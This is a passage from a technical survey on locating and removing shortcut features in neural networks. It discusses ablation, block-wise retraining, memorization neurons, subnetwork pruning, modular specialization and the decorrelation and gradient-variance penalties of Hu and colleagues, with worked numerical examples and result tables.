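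However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages in image networks trained on the CIFAR-10 collection. A likely reason is that many units in such networks output zero for most images, so later layers receive zeros more often than they receive the average value.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes an option to search for the constant that gives the lowest loss instead of guessing one. Any remaining harm then comes from losing the module's information, not from a badly chosen constant.

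Another option is resampling, which replaces the module's output with its output on a different example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a value that the module really produces. If the two labels are equally common, resampling module 2's output from a random example gives a loss of 0.41 on both datasets, compared with 0.31 for averaging. The loss is higher because the random output still pushes the prediction toward the wrong label half the time, whereas the average contributes nothing. The training loss still rises and the held-out loss still falls, so the diagnosis is the same.

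It is therefore worth checking that a result holds for more than one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) runs its main experiments on language models with zeros, then repeats them with averages.

### Mixed and redundant modules

A module that encodes both core and spurious features can pass an ablation test, just as it can pass the gradient test. Switching off the merged module from the earlier example reduces the network's predictions to chance. The loss rises from 0.18 to 0.69 in training and from 0.64 to 0.69 on the held-out data, so the merged module looks like a core module.

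Resampling can reveal the shortcut if we replace the merged module's output with its output on another example that has the same label but a randomly chosen background. This changes only the spurious part and keeps the core information the same. The loss rises from 0.18 to 0.41 on the training data and falls from 0.64 to 0.41 on the held-out data, which is the pattern of a shortcut. The method requires labels for the suspected feature, or images like those in Waterbirds, where one can paste the same bird onto a new background.

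Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because a module may seem unimportant when another one carries the same information. If two copies of module 2 each have a gate weight of 0.5, switching off one lowers the held-out loss from 0.64 to 0.45, and switching off both lowers it to 0.31. In this case, switching off one copy is enough to show that the module affects the loss. But if the predictor gave both copies full weight and capped their combined contribution at 1, switching off only one would not change the loss.

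Testing pairs of modules can detect this. Eight modules make only 28 pairs, but a large network has too many pairs of neurons to test them all in practice.

In networks whose layers run in sequence, later layers can also compensate for an earlier one that has been switched off. "The Hydra Effect" describes such self-repair in language models. Parallel modules each receive the original input rather than another module's output, so they can't respond to each other this way, and any compensation has to come from the predictor.

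Like gate gradients, ablation measures only what a module outputs, so it cannot detect when the shortcut has kept a module from learning the core feature.

### Retraining blocks on clean and skewed data

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025), which found that shortcuts are spread throughout networks, addresses this limit by retraining. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six consecutive blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on clean data, in which the spurious feature does not predict the label, and the others on skewed data, in which it does.

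Simply swapping blocks between two finished networks would give each block inputs it had never seen. To avoid this, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the networks in parallel:

1. Start a clean network and a mixed network from identical weights.
2. In each round, take a batch of clean images and create a skewed version of the same batch.
3. Update the clean network on the clean batch.
4. Update the chosen blocks of the mixed network on the skewed batch.
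5. Copy the remaining blocks of the mixed network from the clean network.

The blocks trained on skewed data thus adapt gradually to their clean neighbors. Reversing the roles puts blocks trained on clean data into a network trained on skewed data. Every block gets the same amount of training, and only the skew in the data differs.

They skewed three datasets. In CIFAR-10, they blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each image so that the digit indicated the class. In Waterbirds, they matched the background to the bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they sampled the images so that gender predicted hair color. The skew applied to either 15 in 16 images or 127 in 128. They tested three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Ti.

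The quantity to explain is the extra error on clean test images that results from training on skewed data. For DeiT-Ti with the stronger watermark and the more frequent skew, the error rate rose from 3.4% to 17.5%, an increase of 14.1 points. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured each block's part in this increase in two ways:

$$\text{encoding}_i = \frac{\mathrm{er}(\text{all skewed}) - \mathrm{er}(\text{only } i \text{ clean})}{\mathrm{er}(\text{all skewed}) - \mathrm{er}(\text{all clean})},$$

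$$\text{forgetting}_i = \frac{\mathrm{er}(\text{only } i \text{ skewed}) - \mathrm{er}(\text{all clean})}{\mathrm{er}(\text{all skewed}) - \mathrm{er}(\text{all clean})}.$$

Here $\mathrm{er}$ is the error rate on clean test images. Spurious feature encoding is the share of the extra error that disappears when block $i$ comes from the clean network and the other blocks train on skewed data. Core feature forgetting is the share of the extra error that appears when block $i$ comes from the skewed network and the other blocks train on clean data.

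Encoding and forgetting come from separate divisions of the extra error, so they are not parts of one total. In each division, the other blocks account for the rest.

### No single block explains the shortcut

The table shows the results for DeiT-Ti in percent. Block 0 is the first layer and block 5 is the final linear layer. The upper two rows give the results of changing one block at a time. The lower two give the amount that each new block adds when changing the first block, then the first two, and so on.

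| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, single block | 0.1 | 33.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 | 25.4 | 0.1 | 151 |
| Forgetting, single block | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Encoding, added in order | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Forgetting, added in order | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 | 100 |

No single block accounts for the whole shortcut, and the shares in the upper rows don't add up to 100%. We would expect this if the shortcut depends on several blocks working together. Suppose one block has to extract the watermark and another has to pass it on. Making either block clean removes the whole shortcut, so each has an encoding share of 100% and the shares sum to 200%. Training only one of them on skewed data creates no shortcut, so both forgetting shares are zero. Similarly, in ablation,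 the effects of switching off single modules need not add up to the effect of switching off all of them.

The results in the lower rows include these interactions. Taking the first three blocks of DeiT-Ti from the clean network removes 81% of the extra error, even though the remaining blocks train on skewed data. The early and middle blocks therefore encode most of the spurious correlation.

Forgetting is concentrated in the final layer. If the first five blocks come from the skewed network and only the final layer is trained on clean data, about 20% of the extra error remains. Most of the core information must therefore still reach the final layer, which mainly fails to use it, so "forgetting" is a slightly misleading name. This fits the earlier evidence that retraining the final layer can undo much of a shortcut's harm.

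Where a network encodes a spurious feature depends on the feature. On CelebA, block 4 added the largest share for all four architectures, between 59% and 65%. Recognizing a person's gender takes more processing than recognizing a watermark, so it makes sense that the network encodes it later. The dataset and architecture together explain 83.8% of the variation in where encoding takes place according to the paper's results section, but 87.0% according to its introduction. For forgetting, the main factors were the optimizer and the frequency of the skew, which together explain 57.0% or 62.3% of the variation.

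Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that no block contributes much more than the others. This is fair for DeiT-Ti but less so for ConvNeXt-T, where the shortcut involves several blocks and still depends heavily on block 3. Making only that block clean removed 76% of the extra error on CIFAR-10 and 78% on Waterbirds, compared with 44% and 51% for the next most important block.

Making a block clean can also increase the error. With VGG-11 on CelebA, making only block 4 clean raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%, an encoding share of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block was poorly suited to carrying the spurious feature, so the other blocks mixed that feature with the core features and corrupted them. A module's contribution therefore depends on how the other modules adapt to it.

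The low forgetting shares of single blocks come from networks pretrained on ImageNet. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained VGG-11 from scratch on the watermarked images, each of three skewed blocks was enough on its own to produce about 60% of the extra error. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 13 to 28 points, but they suggest that pretraining protects the core features.

Tsoy and Konstantinov retrained networks on skewed data with a different learning rate in one or two blocks, or with all blocks but one frozen. Encoding and forgetting scores helped predict which of these changes reduced the shortcut, but not the effect of changing weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

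One could apply the same method to parallel modules by training a chosen module on clean data and the others on skewed data. This requires clean data and a lot of compute, since the single-block results for pretrained networks alone took 3,840 training runs. Ablation needs no retraining, so it is a better first test.

### Evidence for a few critical neurons

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that spurious memorization is concentrated in a small set of neurons. In the paper, spurious memorization means that a network classifies unusual training examples correctly by memorizing them but cannot classify similar new examples.

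They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and treated each channel of a convolutional layer as a neuron. For each group of images, they ranked the channels by the size of the loss gradient. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the training images. They repeated the test with the channels that had the largest weights.

With channels chosen by gradient, accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on the two groups with mismatched backgrounds and by at most 2.15 points on the two groups with matching backgrounds. Replacing the channels' weights with small random values gave similar results, while adding random noise to the existing weights had a much smaller effect.

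The effect was largely limited to the training images. When You and colleagues removed the three channels with the largest weights, accuracy on images of waterbirds on land changed by 10.72 points on the training set but only 0.31 points on the test set. This is the main evidence that the channels store particular examples rather than a general rule.

However, these changes involve few images. The training set has about 56 waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.72 points is six images. The largest change, 11.96 points, is 22 of about 184 landbirds on water.

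Another possible explanation is that almost any damage to the network could change its predictions for images with mismatched birds and backgrounds, because many of them were probably near the decision boundary. Before any channels were removed, the network correctly classified 48% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land in training, compared with over 97% in the other two groups. Removing randomly chosen channels would test this explanation. The experiments with random values and noise don't test it, because they changed the same selected channels.

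Memorization also can't easily explain the results for larger numbers of channels. Training accuracy on landbirds on water was 12 points higher than test accuracy, and memorization could have added roughly that much. Removing the five channels with the largest weights changed training accuracy by 20.7 points, so some of the damage was probably to more general features.

You et al. also tried to counteract the memorization. They made a copy of the network without its top 0.01% of neurons, then fine-tuned the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9% for ResNet-50 and from 52.7% to 76.5% for a small vision transformer. But the gain depended strongly on other training choices, so it is only indirect evidence about the removed neurons. With ResNet-50, it fell from 16.9 to 7.3 points when they used a different loss for the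 labels.

### Two meanings of "located"

The two studies are compatible because they locate different things. In one, You and colleagues looked for the neurons that help a network remember the exceptions to a shortcut. Switching these neurons off makes the network worse on mismatched training images, whereas switching off the shortcut itself should make it better on them, as in the example with two modules. In the other, Tsoy and Konstantinov measured which blocks contribute to errors on clean test images, which is closer to locating the shortcut.

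In the artificial classification task in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), ordinary training generalized well when the examples had no individual quirks to memorize. When they had such quirks, the network first learned the spurious feature and then memorized the exceptions to it, so it could fit the training data without properly learning the core feature. The same network could therefore contain both a shortcut spread across many layers and a few neurons that store the exceptions.

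The two studies also examine different units. A block contains many channels, so a few important channels in different layers would look like a contribution from several blocks. You et al. found critical neurons in several of the early layers. Neither study tested whether a small set of channels, spread over many layers, carries most of the shortcut. Ahsan et al. succeeded by muting 1% of an autoencoder's units, which suggests that this is possible, at least within a single layer.

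The memorization result is a reason to run ablations on held-out data. A module that stores the exceptions can look like a core module on training images, because switching it off lowers accuracy on the mismatched groups. Switching it off should make little difference on new images.

### Searching for better subnetworks

Other researchers search for a whole set of parts to remove instead of testing parts one at a time. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) showed that a network that relies on a shortcut can contain a subnetwork that does not. They trained a network on images of digits whose color nearly always matched the digit, then tested it on images where the color was random. They froze the trained weights and learned which connections to keep for recognizing digits. The resulting subnetwork generalized much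 better than the full network.

That search used images with random colors, which are not normally available, so Zhang and colleagues developed a version that selects connections using only the training data and then retrains them from their initial weights. It raised test accuracy from 58% to 73%, compared with 99% for a network trained on images without the color shortcut. On photographs of objects pasted onto scenery, the gain was only about 2 points.

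Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* that most evidence for such subnetworks relied on unbiased examples, and argued that existing searches may fail when the spurious correlation is strong. *Debiasing surgeon* (2024) looked for subnetworks that work without fine-tuning.

The method of De Moura Matos and colleagues also leaves the trained weights unchanged. It needs no unbiased training set, but it needs a label for the spurious feature in each training image, which it uses to give more weight to images that don't follow the correlation. When the background color matched the digit in 99.7% of training images, the method raised accuracy on unbiased images from 66.1% to 90.8%.

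On a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class had its own type of image corruption, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 55.4% when 95% of the training images followed the pattern. At 99%, it fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, with a spread of 11 points between runs. With so few exceptions, the network may not have learned the core features well enough for any subnetwork to use them.

Even a successful search doesn't show that the removed parts contained the shortcut. The earlier pair of neurons output $c+s$ and $c-s$, where $s$ is the spurious feature. If we add a second copy of the first neuron, the three outputs sum to $3c+s$, so a classifier that adds them up has a shortcut. Removing either copy of $c+s$ leaves $2c$, which eliminates the shortcut. Since the removed neuron is identical to one the network keeps, the shortcut was in the combination of neurons, not in the removed neuron itself.

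## Training modules that can be told apart

The tests in the last three sections work best when each module carries one feature, because they can miss a shortcut in a module that carries several. This is a reason to train modules to specialize. Training also has to avoid collapse, in which the network uses only some of its modules.

### How far ordinary training falls short

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured specialization on artificial data for which they knew the ideal division of labor. In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a code $c$ that selects one of $R$ rules. Each rule has its own coefficients:

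$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

The network has as many modules as there are rules, so ideally each module handles one rule. If all rules are equally common and $p(m)$ is the average share of the gate weight that goes to module $m$, one measure of collapse is

$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m).$$

It is 0 when the network uses all modules equally and 1 when at least one module is never active. For specialization, one of their measures is

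$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R},$$

where $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between modules and rules, meaning how much the active module reveals about the rule. Here 0 is perfect specialization and 1 is none. An invented example with four rules shows that the two measures can disagree completely.

| How the gates divide the work | Collapse $C_W$ | Lack of specialization $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
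| Two modules take one rule each, a third takes two, the fourth is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on 2 to 32 rules. Some were undivided, some learned their own gates, and some had preset gates that assigned each rule its own module. The networks with preset gates performed best in most comparisons. Those that learned their gates were only slightly better than the undivided ones, and they suffered from collapse and poor specialization, which worsened as the number of rules grew. Giving the gates only the rule code as input helped a little. The networks that learned their gates could represent the ideal solution, but ordinary training did not find it.

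The experiments used unlimited data and generic training settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. But the number of modules always matched the number of rules, whereas in practice nobody knows how many factors there are, which probably makes specialization harder.

A common remedy for collapse is to penalize uneven use of the modules, but this may not make them specialize, as the last row of the table suggests. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on language models with eight modules, each trained on five to eight text classification tasks. It measured purity, the share of a module's gradient that comes from its dominant task. Two versions of the penalty raised the share of modules in regular use from 52% to 73% and 75%, but purity stayed at 0.44. Li and colleagues then rewarded the gates for sending examples with similar gradients to the same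 module. Purity rose to 0.56, and accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.0%.

Even a perfectly pure module could contain a shortcut, though, because a module that serves only the animal task can still encode both the animal and the background.

### Sparsity and competition

Specialization can also emerge in a network with no predefined modules. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers to perform five arithmetic tasks, such as $a+b$, $ab$ and $a(a+b)$, on the same two inputs. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and pushes many weights to zero.

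After training, they switched off one weight at a time and recorded how much each task's output changed. The weights that mattered most to a task formed its module. When they kept only those weights, the network still did well on that task and worse on the others. They could also connect the modules for addition and multiplication to compute $a(a+b)$ without retraining.

The penalty made a large difference, mainly in the deeper layers. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on a single task. In the third hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first layer remained largely shared. An L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights and rarely makes them exactly zero, produced larger and less specialized modules.

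The main worry for finding shortcuts is that, in the paper's theoretical analysis, strongly correlated features make the separation less stable. Core and spurious features are by definition correlated in the training data, and the experiments did not include a spurious correlation.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer into groups of neurons and made the groups compete for inputs. For each image $x$, the group with the largest activations stays on and the others output zero. A softmax turns the sizes of the activations into shares $q(x)$, and training adds the loss

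$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} H\big(q(x_j)\big) - H(\bar{q}),$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $\bar{q}$ is the average of their shares, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. The first term rewards a clear winner for each image, and the second rewards equal use of the groups over the whole batch.

With four groups and 100 classes of photographs, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between class and winning group rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a possible 1.39. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

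An ablation test gave weaker support. Rossigneux and Haroun switched off each group and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes that mainly used it with the loss on all other classes. In one layer, the difference was 11.0 points, close to the 10.6 points in an ordinary network. The advantage was clear only in the next layer, where the difference was 18.2 points, against 6.8 in the ordinary network.

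A more basic limitation is that this method sorts images rather than features. Only one group is active for a picture of a dog, so that group has to carry everything the layer contributes to recognizing the dog, including any background the network uses as a shortcut. The rules in Mittal and colleagues' data create the same problem, because each module has to process both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Finding a shortcut requires a separate module for each feature, and a high score for specialization by class or by rule does not show that the network has them.

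### Steering updates into a chosen module

If somebody has labels for the feature in question, they can decide in advance where the network should learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the gradients during training. For a module with activations $h$, they replace the output with

$$m \odot h + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(h),$$

where $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but passes no gradient back. The mask $m$ depends on the training example. Where it is 1, the example updates the module as usual. Where it is 0, the example has no effect on the module through that output. The sum equals $h$ in both cases, so the network's predictions don't change, only what each part learns from.

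In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They passed gradients from images of 0 to 4 only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. They also applied an L1 penalty to the encoding. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant. This is a demanding test, because an encoding trained on only five of the digits normally contains enough information to reconstruct the other five.

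The labels don't have to be complete. When the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. The researchers suggest that once a module has learned a feature from the labeled examples, it also helps on similar unlabeled ones, which reduces the training pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same feature. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They confined the updates from flagged examples of an unwanted behavior to added parameters, and removing those parameters also reduced forms of the behavior that nobody had flagged.

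Applying this to shortcuts is difficult. In a network for animals and scenes, the animal module could still learn to use the background even if the scene task never updated it, because the background also helps predict the animal during training. Updating that module only on a balanced set of images would avoid the problem, but datasets such as Waterbirds contain few images with mismatched animals and backgrounds.

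Cloud and colleagues found that the method's results were sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask, and that removing a region often harmed other abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the original version of the method slows training considerably. When the aim was to remove knowledge of biology, a model trained with it finished at about the loss that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of training.

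### Decorrelating the modules

Hu and colleagues' training method requires no labels for the spurious feature and no decision about what each module should learn. It adds four penalties to the task losses, covering the correlation between modules, the total gate weight, the balance of that weight across modules, and the variance of the gate gradients across environments.

The first penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decor}} = \lambda_{\text{decor}} \sum_{i<j} \big\|\rho\big(\Phi_i(X), \Phi_j(X)\big)\big\|_F^2.$$

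Here $\rho$ is a table of Pearson correlations, computed over a batch of examples $X$, between every number in module $i$'s output and every number in module $j$'s. The double bars mean squaring the entries and adding them up for each pair of modules, and these totals are then summed over all pairs. With eight modules that output 16 numbers each, there are 7,168 correlations to reduce. Numbers in the same module's output can correlate freely.

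Zero correlation rules out only linear dependence, so two modules with uncorrelated outputs can still share information. Suppose module 1 outputs $-1$, $0$ or $1$ equally often and module 2 outputs the square of that number. The correlation is zero, but module 1's output determines module 2's. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also tried to minimize an estimate of mutual information, which would cover nonlinear dependence, but training became unstable and the results were no better.

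The penalty has a second problem, which matters more for shortcuts. In the earlier two-module example, module 1 outputs the label and module 2 outputs a spurious feature that matches the label in 90% of training cases. The two outputs have a correlation of 0.8, so the penalty is high even though the modules separate the features perfectly. The network could remove the correlation by changing module 2's output from $c_2$ to $c_2 - 0.8c_1$, which mixes the two features. When a confounder links the factors, decorrelating the modules can therefore make them less distinct. This may matter less in Multi-MNIST, where the digits are paired at random and the correlations are probably weaker.

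### Sparse and balanced gates

The next two penalties apply to the table of gate weights $A$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}} = \lambda_{\text{sps}} \sum_{t,i} A_{t,i} - \lambda_{\text{bal}}\, H(a), \qquad a_i = \frac{\sum_t A_{t,i}}{\sum_{t,j} A_{t,j}}.$$

The sparsity term penalizes every gate weight, so each task should keep only the modules it needs. The balance term rewards a high entropy of $a$, the share of the total gate weight that each module receives. Without this term, all tasks might use the same few modules.

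Neither term distinguishes core modules from spurious ones. In the earlier example of a network for animals and scenes, the animal task had gate weights of 0.9 and 0.4 on the animal and background modules, and the scene task had 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy is 0.685, close to the maximum of 0.693, so the balance term would hardly change these weights. The sparsity term pushes all four down equally hard, and the weights that help most on the training data survive. These may include the animal task's weight on the background module if the background is a strong shortcut.

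The sparsity term also depends on the scale of the modules' outputs, because doubling them all and halving the gate weights cuts the penalty in half without changing any prediction.

### Penalizing gradients that differ between environments

The last penalty is the only one that uses a change in the spurious correlation. It builds on invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features on which one and the same predictor is optimal in every environment. In practice, that method penalizes the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the predictor, since this gradient is zero at an optimum. Hu and colleagues argue that this works poorly with several tasks, because their predictors are complex enough to bring the gradients to zero while still using the shortcut. They therefore hold the predictors fixed and penalize only the gradients of the gate weights:

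$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{e} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\left\|\nabla_{A_t} R_t^e - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e'}\nabla_{A_t} R_t^{e'}\right\|^2.$$

Here $R_t^e$ is the loss of task $t$ in environment $e$, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Hu and colleagues used two, the training set and the validation set (data held out for use during development). Like the gradient comparison, the penalty cannot detect a shortcut that works equally well in both. An alternative penalizes the size of the gradients, but Hu and colleagues preferred the variance because all the gradients are large early in training, and penalizing them directly might interfere with learning.

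With two environments, the penalty for a single gate is a quarter of the squared difference between its two gradients. In the earlier two-module example, with both gates fully open, the penalty is 0.023 for the core module and 0.061 for the spurious one, 0.085 in total. If the core module's gate stays open, the total is lowest when the spurious module's gate is closed, which is the desired result.

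But closing the gate lowers the total only to 0.046. Opening it slightly would still lower the training loss and raise the held-out loss, so the two gradients still differ. The penalty also updates the modules, and training could lower it further by making the spurious module less informative. That would conflict with any other task that needs the feature.

The training loss meanwhile continues to reward the shortcut. Hu and colleagues gave the variance penalty a weight of 5. In this example, the spurious gate then settles at about 0.37. The held-out loss is 0.41, compared with 0.64 when the gate is fully open and 0.31 when it is closed. Adding the sparsity term, with their weight of 0.2, closes the gate almost completely. (This leaves out the balance term, which also depends on the other tasks' gates.)

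Here the sparsity term alone would nearly close the gate, but only because the core module predicts the label perfectly. If the core module were less reliable in training than the spurious one, the sparsity term would favor the shortcut, and only the variance penalty would discourage it.

### What each part adds

Hu and colleagues compared their method with plain multi-task training and several alternatives on five benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage improvement over plain multi-task training. PCGrad and GradVac adjust the tasks' conflicting gradients, and neither is designed to deal with spurious correlations.

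| | Multi-MNIST | MovieLens | Taskonomy | CityScape | NYUv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 4.5 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| GradVac | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, no variance penalty | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, full method | 8.1 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

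The full method did better than these alternatives on every benchmark. (The version that penalizes the size of the gradients averaged 5.2% and was slightly ahead on CityScape, with 2.9%.) But the full method's average gain of 5.5% does not measure how much of a shortcut it removed. PCGrad and GradVac gained 3.5% by reducing conflict between the tasks, and part of the full method's gain may come from a similar effect.

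The variance penalty accounts for 2.5 points of the average gain, which is better evidence that shortcuts were involved. However, Hu and colleagues don't state whether their method without the penalty also trained on the validation data, as the competing methods did. If it didn't, some of the 2.5 points could come from the validation labels, which the full method uses in its penalty.

On Multi-MNIST, they also removed the other parts one at a time.

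| Version of the method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.915 |
| Without the balance term | 0.908 |
| Without the sparsity term | 0.903 |
| Without either gate penalty | 0.891 |
| Without decorrelation | 0.882 |
| Plain multi-task training | 0.846 |

The deviations are around 0.02, so the effects of removing only the balance or the sparsity term could be due to chance. Decorrelation seems to matter most. Replacing it with a β-VAE, a standard way to learn separate factors by reconstructing the input, gave 0.896. Hu and colleagues suggest that the β-VAE uses capacity on factors that no task needs.

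The number of modules matters too. They varied it while keeping the combined output at 128 numbers, so that more modules meant smaller ones.

| Modules | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.824 | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.911 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.882 |

Most of the gain comes from going from one module to two, which makes sense for images with two digits. With 128 modules, each outputs a single number, so decorrelation applies to every pair of numbers. This is probably too restrictive, since a good description of a digit may need several correlated numbers.

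Modular structure alone can add little accuracy when the shortcut is strong. In *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022) trained networks on colored digits whose color predicted the label in training but was misleading in the test. Penalties that encouraged specialized, reusable features raised accuracy from 35.2% to 38.2%. Most of the improvement came from invariant risk minimization, which compares training environments and reached 67.7% alone and 71.9% when combined with the penalties.

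### Whether the shortcut is gone

Hu and colleagues repeated their gradient comparison on MovieLens after training with the full method. Several modules, including module 5, had looked harmful before, but now every module had a positive reading. They interpret this to mean that each module was either unused in training or still useful on the validation data. The top words of the module for children's films were now "Pink", "Parenthood", "Alice" and "Jungle", at least two of which fit children's films well.

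This check is circular because the variance penalty trains the network to make its gate gradients similar on the training and validation data, and the check compares gradients on the same two datasets. A good result shows that the training achieved its objective, but the shortcut could still return in data from a third period. Hu and colleagues also used the validation data to choose the network's basic settings.

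A network could keep the penalty low while still using the shortcut. If it fits every training and validation example confidently, the gate gradients are close to zero on both datasets, and so is their variance. Hu and colleagues argue in an appendix that their method avoids overfitting the validation data because those data affect only the gate weights. But in their pseudocode, the penalty also updates the modules, so the network could fit the validation labels that way.

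Accuracy on a third dataset would be more convincing, and the paper describes separate test sets for this. For Multi-MNIST, however, it is unclear which data the results come from. The paper reports the accuracy of 0.915 with eight modules as both a tuning result and the final result. It also reports validation accuracies of 0.846 for plain multi-task training and 0.874 for single-task training, which match the averages of the final results. The final results may therefore come from the data used for tuning and for the penalty.

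On MovieLens, the only benchmark with a detailed account of a shortcut, the mean squared error fell only slightly, from 0.892 to 0.884, with deviations of 0.005 and 0.006. The difference is about the size of the two deviations combined, so its reliability depends on how many runs went into each average. If module 5 did carry a harmful shortcut, removing it made little difference to the error across all ratings, though the effect on children's films could have been larger.

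The heatmaps for Multi-MNIST are better evidence. After the correction, each module responded to one side of the image, and the predictor for each digit relied mainly on the correct side. No term in the loss directly rewards attention to one side, so this result is not circular in the same way. But Hu and colleagues don't report the spurious score for the corrected network, although they used that score to demonstrate the problem.

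A proper check would compute that score on pairs of digits not used for training, the penalty or the tuning. It would also help to replace only the left digit in these images and count how often the prediction for the right digit changes. For MovieLens, one could reserve a third period of ratings and compare the gate gradients there, with error bars from resampling whole films.

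## When nobody knows the confounder

A third period of ratings would expose a shortcut only if the spurious correlation differed in that period. The same limit applies to every comparison between training and held-out data. Suppose the spurious module in the earlier two-module example matches the label in 90% of held-out cases, just as it does in training. Its gate gradient is then −0.057 on both datasets, and closing its gate raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.31 on both. The penalty on gradient variance is zero, and none of these measures identifies the module as spurious.

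A small change in the correlation can also go unnoticed. The module's held-out gradient changes sign only when agreement with the label falls below about 81%. At 85%, the gradient is −0.026, so the module looks a little less useful but not harmful.

Measuring results separately for each group would still reveal the module, but someone has to label the groups, and they can only do that if they already suspect the feature. Reading a feature from activations has the same requirement.

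### A changed gradient without a shortcut

The comparison can also make a core module look harmful when it isn't. This can happen if the held-out images are blurry, as in an earlier example, or if the label frequencies change.

Suppose a module detects horns, which appear in 80% of cow pictures and 20% of other pictures, and half of the training pictures show cows. The module adds 2.77 to the logit when it detects horns, and the predictor always subtracts 1.39. The predicted probability of a cow is then 80% with horns and 20% without. Both are correct, so the training gradient is zero.

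In the held-out data, only 10% of the pictures show cows. Horns are as common as before among cows and among other animals, but most pictures with horns now show other animals. The network still gives any picture with horns an 80% probability of showing a cow. The gate gradient rises to +0.35, and closing the gate lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.36, so both tests would wrongly flag a core module as a shortcut.

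Here, weighting the held-out examples so that cows again make up half of the total brings the gradient back to zero. This works when only the label frequencies have changed. If the new pictures are also harder, the gradient can still differ from zero.

### Two explanations for the same data

A better method of reading the network cannot solve the problem of an unchanged confounder. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using an example with two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label. The data come from two environments of equal size. The table gives the share of cases in which each feature matches the label under two accounts of how the data arose.

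| | $X_1$ matches | $X_2$ matches |
|---|---|---|
| Account A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Account A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Account A, pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Account B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Account B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Account B, pooled | 75% | 85% |

In account A, $X_1$ produces the label and is the core feature, while $X_2$ is spurious. In account B, the roles are reversed. The pooled data are the same in every respect under either account. For example, both features match the label in 63.75% of cases.

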